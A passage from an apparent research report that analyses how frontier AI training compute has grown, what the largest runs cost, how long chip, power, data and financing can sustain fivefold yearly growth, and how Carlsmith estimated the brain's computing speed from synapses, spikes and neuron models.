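| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | about a quarter |

The shares compare the logarithms of the rates, because the rates multiply. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly for the same group. The gap arises because some developers report the number of chips but not the training time, while others do the reverse. Among models with all three figures, their product grows by a factor of 4.3 a year, close to the direct measurement.

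Utilisation seems to have contributed little to the growth. Only 22 of the models have a utilisation estimate, and among those it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with an interval that includes no growth.

Two training runs show how the sources of growth combine. In 2016 Google used 800 graphics processors for NASv3, a system that searched for good network designs. In 2024 Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Epoch AI's data on cluster sizes. The number of chips rose about twentyfold, while training compute rose about 17,000-fold. Faster chips, longer runs and any change in utilisation must account for the remaining factor of roughly 840.

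The rates in the table account for growth of about 4.2 times a year, but training compute for the top five language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Based on 38 models, Epoch AI finds that training time in this narrower group has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). More chips and faster chips must then account for the remaining factor of about 3.6, or somewhat less if utilisation also improved. If chip speed rose by the table's factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips would have grown about 2.5 times a year. This figure is rough because it combines different samples, but it suggests that the largest language models depend even more on bigger clusters. They will have to depend on them more still if runs stop getting longer around 2027, as Epoch AI expects.

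### The largest known runs

A fitted growth rate should also roughly reproduce the training compute of record-setting models. In 2024 Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at 4 and 5 times a year and found that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra both fell between the two lines. The same test now extends to Grok 3 and Grok 4, using Epoch AI's training compute figure for each model and 3.1e23 FLOP for GPT-3.

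| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Growth per year since GPT-3 | FLOP expected at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 4.5 | 2.8e25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 4.2 | 9.0e25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 4.4 | 6.2e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 4.2 | 1.2e27 |

All four models fall below the line for 5 times a year, and Grok 4 used less than half the compute that line predicts. This does not refute the fitted rate, because the starting point, GPT-3, was unusually large for its time, which makes later growth look slower. If the series starts seven months earlier with T5-11B, the largest language model at the time with 3.3e22 FLOP, growth up to Grok 4 is 5.4 times a year. The fit also uses the five largest models at each date, so it need not pass through the largest one.

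The estimate for Grok 4, the last data point, is also uncertain. If the true total were a third of the estimate, growth since GPT-3 would be 3.4 times a year, and if it were three times the estimate, growth would be 5.3 times a year. Epoch AI has already revised comparable figures. For example, it listed Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and lowered the figure by about a quarter in its later table.

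The agreement is less impressive as a test of forecasting, because Epoch AI chose its growth range of 4 to 5 times a year after seeing GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Someone working in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to July 2025 at those rates gives 1.2e26 and 6.1e27 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute lies between these two estimates, but they differ by a factor of fifty.

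### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The model trained with the most compute is less likely to be the best one than it used to be. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train as OpenAI's previous model. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 2.1e26 FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train.

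Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) begins with post-training, which is all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older kind.

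OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and suitable problems take time to write and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead of OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

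Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar account from people in the industry. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, wrote that there was still "a lot of low-hanging fruit in reasoning" and that pre-training was on hold until reasoning caught up. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, said the companies were spending a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research computing was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

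Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-5's training compute at 5e25 FLOP, assuming that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 200% to the compute of pre-training. For a total of 5e25, pre-training would have taken between 1.7e25 and 4.5e25 FLOP. The assumed range is very wide. For any given amount of pre-training, the total at the top is 2.7 times the total at the bottom. Even so, it is hard to reach GPT-4.5's level of 2.1e26 FLOP. With 4.5e25 FLOP of pre-training, reinforcement learning would have had to use 3.6 times as much compute as pre-training.

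The estimate for GPT-4.5 is less reliable than the one for GPT-5. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4e25 FLOP, apparently inferred from its test scores. If that were right, GPT-5 would have used about 20% less compute than GPT-4.5 instead of about 75% less, and a 20% gap is well within the error of either estimate. The higher estimate for GPT-4.5 is more recent and fits better with what OpenAI probably spent, so it seems justified to say that GPT-5 probably used less.

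GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Over two and a half years, that is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A forecast that applied the fivefold rate to the best available models would have been far too high for this period.

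Epoch AI expected the lull to be short. Post-training compute can grow quickly while it is a small part of the total, and by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. Once it makes up a large share, each further tripling requires nearly tripling total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

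### Since mid-2025

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI's forecast remains untested. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks Astra first on its capabilities index in September 2026 and gives no figure for the model's training compute. The high score does not reveal how much compute Astra used, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

The same gap affects the whole trend. If the largest training run grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 5e27 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about 4e27 at 4.2 times a year. No published estimate confirms a run of that size. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists studies of chips, data centres and spending from November and early December 2026, but no estimate for a new training run. In its September summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. That summary may be out of date, though, because the largest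 data centre it gave was less than half the size of the one on the November dashboard.

The dashboard's fitted trend appears to end well before November 2026. Epoch AI states there that training compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5 times a year. The series would therefore end in autumn 2025 if counted from the start of 2020, or in early 2026 if counted from GPT-3. Whether training compute has kept growing at the same pace since mid-2025 is therefore unverified.

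An independent commentator informally guesses that some 2026 models used about 1.3e27 FLOP in pre-training. The guess assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak, and no developer has confirmed those inputs. A run of that size would use 2.6 times Grok 4's total training compute, but only about a quarter of the compute expected by the end of 2026 if growth were 5 times a year.

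Enough hardware exists for a training run on the trend line. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak 16-bit performance, the whole data centre would perform 5e27 FLOP in about 100 days. SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, said in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 there in May 2026. In the same filing, it disclosed that it was renting out part of its computing capacity to Anthropic, so the size of the data centre sets only an upper limit on the compute available for Grok 5.

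## What do training runs cost, and how long can the growth last?

The largest training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only as long as developers can afford the rising cost and get enough chips, electricity and data.

### Renting and owning

One way to price a training run is to multiply the chip time by what it costs to rent:

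training cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800. At $2 an hour, the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would cost $62 million, and DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would cost $5.3 million. At the same price, a run of 1e25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation would cost about $14 million.

Rental prices include the owner's profit and change with demand. In 2026 they rose by about 30%, so a run using the same amount of compute became more expensive.

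A developer that owns its chips can use them for other work after a training run, so it spreads their purchase price over the years they are in use and counts only a share towards each run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner writes off the $38 billion evenly over five years, the site costs $8.5 billion a year, and a training run that fills it for 100 days costs $2.3 billion. Writing it off over four years raises the cost of the run to $2.8 billion.

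Neither calculation includes staff. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of development, including experiments, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. Electricity matters much more as a limit on how many chips can run than as an expense.

### From 2.4 to 3.5 times a year

A training run's compute is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in compute.

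The figures are consistent, but their match is weak evidence that each is right. Epoch AI gives the cost rate in a single sentence, without a method or an uncertainty range, and may have derived it from the other two. Chip performance per dollar has also risen unevenly. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

An older estimate, that training costs grow 2.4 times a year, is still cited. Cottier, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) fitted it to the most compute-intensive models released since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They spread the cost of each cluster over its working life and added energy, which resembles the owner's calculation above, so the choice between renting and owning probably explains little of the gap.

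The choice of models and years probably explains more. The older sample begins with systems such as Google's translation program GNMT, which Epoch AI estimates cost $200,000 to train, and the image classifier Xception, at $10,000. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if costs grew 2.4 times a year, compute grew about 3.1 times a year. The newer rate is for the top language models since 2020, whose compute grew 5 times a year. Epoch AI has not published an analysis of the difference that would confirm this explanation.

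In 2024 Cottier and his co-authors expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At $2 an hour, the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would have cost $490 million in 2025. At either growth rate, costs would then pass a billion dollars in the first half of 2026, though no published estimate confirms a run that expensive.

### The final run and the rest of the budget

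The final training run of GPT-4.5 cost around $400 million, in a year when OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute. Epoch AI bases its estimate for the run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which multiply to $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

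OpenAI's total for 2024 comes from documents it showed to investors that September. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, which brought the total to $6.8 billion. GPT-4.5's final run cost about 6% of that. The final runs for all of OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of the $5 billion spent on training and research.

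The $6.8 billion covers rented computing but not salaries or what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, and the figure for the last quarter was a projection. Accounting figures for research and development are broader. Citing leaked accounts, Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Only part of the $19.18 billion can be compute, since OpenAI's whole cloud bill that year was reportedly about $16 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes roughly half of OpenAI's compute to inference. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

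In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its stock-market filings support the third-quarter figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of the year rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of $18.8 billion. Subtracting $8.95 billion for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

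Anthropic's total of $8.95 billion for the first half covers all its uses of compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If final training runs took 10–23% of that, the share Denain and Wu found at three other companies, Anthropic spent $0.6–1.3 billion on them in six months, spread over several models.

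A developer could enlarge its final run without a bigger budget by cutting its other uses of compute. Raising the run's share of total compute from 6% to half would make it eight times as expensive, which equals less than two years of growth at 3.5 times a year. The developer would have to give up experiments that improve the next model or turn away paying customers.

### Longer runs

Training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and it probably can't keep growing for long. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so its run can overtake one that goes on too long. Developers also want to release new models often. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a practical ceiling.

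To estimate when training runs will last a full year, Epoch AI compared two trends. Training compute for frontier language models grew 4.8 times a year in the dataset, while the compute that the same hardware could have supplied in a full year grew 3.2 times a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3, based on 19 models). If both trends continue, they meet in March 2029. Epoch AI's analysis gives an interval of February 2028 to November 2030 for that date, but its summary gives 2026 to 2036.

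The ceiling could come sooner. GPT-4.5 trained for roughly four months in mid-2024, and if run length grows 1.4 times a year from there, it reaches a full year around the end of 2027. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario limits runs to six months. But if developers accepted three-year runs, the ceiling would move to 2031.

Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow by a factor of only about 3.6 a year, unless developers increase the computing power used for each run faster than they have so far.

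### The supply of chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. How long this can continue depends on the starting share. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled during that year, so about 13 million of them were sold that year. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours equal 28,000 H100s running for a year.

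| Year | Largest run, in H100-years | H100-equivalents sold that year | Run as a share of new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 28,000 | 13 million | 0.2% |
| 2026 | 140,000 | 33 million | 0.4% |
| 2028 | 3.5 million | 210 million | 1.7% |
| 2030 | 88 million | 1.3 billion | 7% |

At this pace, the largest run would not need all the new capacity until around 2034. The share is higher while a run is in progress, because doing a year's work in four months takes three times as many chips. In 2030, a four-month run of that size would use about 20% of the year's new chips.

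OpenAI used only 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a developer had 15% of the world's AI compute and gave 6% of that to one run, the share OpenAI gave to GPT-4.5, the run would use 0.9% of the world total. On the trends in the table, the largest run passes that level around 2028. To stay on trend after that, a developer would need a larger share of the world's compute or would have to devote a larger share of its own to the run.

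Developers have been increasing their share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster than OpenAI's. Together the two companies used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating capacity at the end of that year. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's capacity triples, their share will reach 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. They would then have little capacity left to take from other users of AI chips, such as recommendation systems, smaller language-model companies and scientific research.

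The chip forecast could be too high or too low. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which models bottlenecks in chip manufacturing, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25 times a year from March 2025 and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. That projection implies about 19 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold. If sales grew 2.5 times a year, the stock would reach nearly 140 million by the end of 2027.

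The size of individual sites may limit training runs more than total chip output does. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run by then would take 2.8e28 FLOP, enough to occupy all of Hyperion for about seven months at 40% utilisation. However, developers can train across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

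### Electricity and data

OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Their power draw grew about 9.5-fold in those two years and their computing capacity about 17-fold, so compute per watt rose by roughly a third each year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, the run in the table's last row would need about 26 GW for a year, or nearly 80 GW for four months. In July 2026 all the AI chips in the world drew only tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

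Supplying that much power to one developer by 2030 would be very hard, though power use worldwide will also have grown by then. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites for a run in 2030 would have to be under construction by 2028. The sites also need grid connections. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

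There is less evidence on when training data will run out. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference that summarises other research, estimates the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, a fivefold annual increase in compute requires 2.2 times as many tokens each year. The largest dataset in the European Commission's 2025 examples has 36 trillion tokens. By a rough calculation, a dataset that size growing at this rate would reach 300 trillion early in 2028.

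Training compute could keep growing even if developers ran out of new text. They could train models on repeated or synthetic text, or with reinforcement learning, though these methods may improve models less than using the same compute on new text would.

### Who will pay?

If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from $490 million for Grok 4, the largest run in July 2030 will cost about $260 billion. At the older rate of 2.4-fold a year, it will cost $39 billion. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 would cover the $39 billion run but less than a fifth of the $260 billion one.

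The money needed to expand chip production also grows quickly. If the compute sold grows 2.5 times a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending has to grow about 1.7 times a year. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has recently grown at about that rate, 70% a year. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI data centres and chips to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's yearly output. Four more years of 70% growth would bring it to about $8 trillion a year.

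Lenders have at least been willing to finance the next step. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of the debt to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres, and Google backs part of the rent.

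Revenue has also grown fast enough to support more borrowing. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised the compute spending it projected to investors by more than 40% between February and July.

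These plans depend on customers continuing to spend more. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion through purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but growth then slowed, with revenue reaching about $17 billion in the third. The cloud companies are also becoming less able to fund their spending from their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of them would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

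### Through 2030, or only to about 2028?

Epoch AI has published both an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how long the growth can last. On its November 2026 dashboard, it says that the trends in training compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". The case for this is that the largest run uses a tiny share of the world's chips, developers can still take capacity from other users, and Anthropic's lenders financed a programme costing several times the company's revenue.

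In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI argues that the leading developers' growth in computing power is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Once these developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth would require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. It does not expect growth to stop suddenly in 2029, since developers would keep their existing chips and keep buying better ones.

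The case for a slowdown is stronger for the end of the decade. Fivefold annual growth until about 2028 looks possible with the sites already planned and the room developers still have to scale up. Sustaining it through 2030 would take a run costing hundreds of billions of dollars and using tens of gigawatts, probably after runs have stopped getting longer. A slowdown after 2028 would reduce compute by less than the difference in growth rates might suggest. If the largest run grows fivefold a year until July 2028 and then 2.5 times a year, it reaches 3.9e29 FLOP in July 2030, a quarter of what uninterrupted growth would give. If it grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar after July 2028, it reaches 1.4e29 FLOP, about an eleventh.

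## How is the brain's speed estimated from its neurons and synapses?

Comparing a training run with a brain also requires an estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP/s. The best-known forecasts use the estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He multiplies the number of connections between brain cells by an estimate of how often signals cross them and by the number of operations assumed for each signal, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

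### What the estimate asks

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, given the right software. A task means producing suitable outputs from given inputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The question leaves aside whether the computer would be conscious. He assumes that a powerful enough computer can do such tasks, and that it has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

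Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only existing bridge is made of steel. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to, and he likewise does not ask how many operations the brain "really" performs. But an engineer who studied the steel bridge might conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough for a new one, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. In the same way, a FLOP/s figure taken from the brain can show that a certain speed is enough without showing that it is necessary.

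### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which most estimates round to 1e11. A neuron receives signals mainly through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. The axon branches at its end and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down the axon. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The usual size of this effect is the synapse's weight.

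Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates how much arithmetic it takes to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough for the model to do the brain's tasks. The method assumes that a process inside a cell can affect those tasks only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out or summarise much of the cell's chemistry.

### Synapses, spikes and operations

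The central calculation multiplies three quantities:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, which multiply to about 1e15 FLOP/s.

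The number of synapses comes from estimates that a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 of them on average. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

Firing rates are also uncertain. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assume an average near 100. Recordings from living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them.

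Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence from energy use. Every spike uses energy, and Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. The figure rises to 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted still used rates as high as 10, which would raise the top of his range to 1e18 FLOP/s.

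The simplest model of a synapse needs one FLOP per spike. When a spike arrives, the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Most estimates of how finely a synapse or a voltage varies are 7 bits or less, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

In a real synapse, a spike triggers the release of chemicals only with some probability, and its effect on the next neuron builds up and fades over several milliseconds. Carlsmith expects the randomness to take little compute to imitate, by drawing from a simple probability distribution. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allowed 40 FLOP per spike for the way the effect changes over time. The upper figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for other details.

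The number of FLOP per spike is the least certain of the three factors. Physical evidence limits the synapse count and the firing rate to a roughly tenfold range each, but no instrument can measure how many operations per spike are enough. That number depends on which details of a synapse matter to what the brain does, and neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits do.

The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed steps, often one millisecond long. A one-millisecond step means 1,000 updates per synapse each second instead of one or fewer, so even at 1 FLOP per update the total is 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering inefficiency that better hardware and software could avoid.

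### Deciding when to fire

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are 1,000 to 10,000 times scarcer than synapses, but a model may have to check each one every millisecond or so, whether or not it fires. The cost therefore comes out about as large as the cost of the synapses. It depends on how detailed the model is:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
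|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2e17 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane and treats the whole neuron as a single point. Izhikevich's model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with two equations.

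Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models predict real spikes fairly well. In one review, these models predicted 60–82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a major type of cell in the cortex, and 60–100% in one type of interneuron. But the experimenters injected current into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, so the tests left out any processing in the dendrites.

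Dendrites can produce their own spikes and can combine neighbouring inputs in ways that a simple sum doesn't capture. One way to model this is to divide the dendrites into sections, add up the inputs to each section, apply a non-linear function to each sum, and add the results at the cell body. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs Anthropic, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation this adds. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP per step when modelled as a single point and 1,120 FLOP when modelled with ten dendritic sections.

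The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the model adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. If the model adds inputs only when a spike arrives, it does far fewer additions, but it may still have to recalculate every section each millisecond. At 10 FLOP per section, ten sections per neuron would take 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and 100 sections would take 1e17. Many more than 100 sections per neuron would exceed the range, unless the model can update them less often.

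In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) review computer models built from tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. In a model of a human pyramidal neuron from the upper layers of the cortex, about 25 sections of the dendrites could each produce a separate electrical event at the same time, compared with 14 in the equivalent rat neuron. Twenty-five sections per neuron would take 2.5e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which still fits, although a realistic section may need more than the 10 FLOP assumed here.

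The same review describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. An artificial network normally needs more than one layer of units to perform this operation, called exclusive or. A computer can do it in a couple of operations, so a neuron can be more versatile than a simple unit without requiring much more computation to imitate.

### Learning, glia and other signals

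The brain can learn new tasks, so a model that matches it has to change with experience. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse for these changes, the same maximum as for transmitting the signal. Under the classic learning rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the neurons on either side, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that gradient descent, the method used to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. The 6ND formula implies that it triples, but the difference is negligible here. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse stores several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30.

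Slow changes in the brain add little to the estimate. In adult mice, for example, only 3–5% of the spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Lennie's energy figures also suggest a modest allowance for learning, since more than half of the energy used in the cortex goes on ordinary signalling. This is weak evidence, because a process that uses little energy in the brain can still take a lot of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. This would raise the estimate, because ion channels considerably outnumber synapses. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

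He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, although some of them clearly matter. In zebrafish, astrocytes, which are a type of glia (non-neuronal brain cells), accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then change its behaviour. But glia are only about as numerous as neurons, so allowing as much computation for each glial cell as for a neuron would at most double the total. One study put a non-neuronal cell's energy use at about 3% of a neuron's. Neuropeptides, which are large signalling molecules, drift between cells and act on whole groups of them, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet. The electric fields of neighbouring neurons shift a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

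Electrical synapses, which connect two neurons directly, are harder to dismiss. They pass signals continuously and within a fraction of a millisecond, so a model may have to update them at every step. In that case, they could account for most of the computation unless they are about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor. He defers to neuroscientists on the other signals too, and acknowledges that the field's priorities may partly reflect what its instruments can detect.

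If synapses, firing and learning each take 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, together they take 3e13 to 3e17. Carlsmith keeps the total at 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

### One neuron as a deep network

The best evidence for a much higher figure is *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), whose 2020 preprint Carlsmith discusses. Beniaguev, Segev and London fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each to get a good match. That network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

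Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when their part of the dendrite is already active. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

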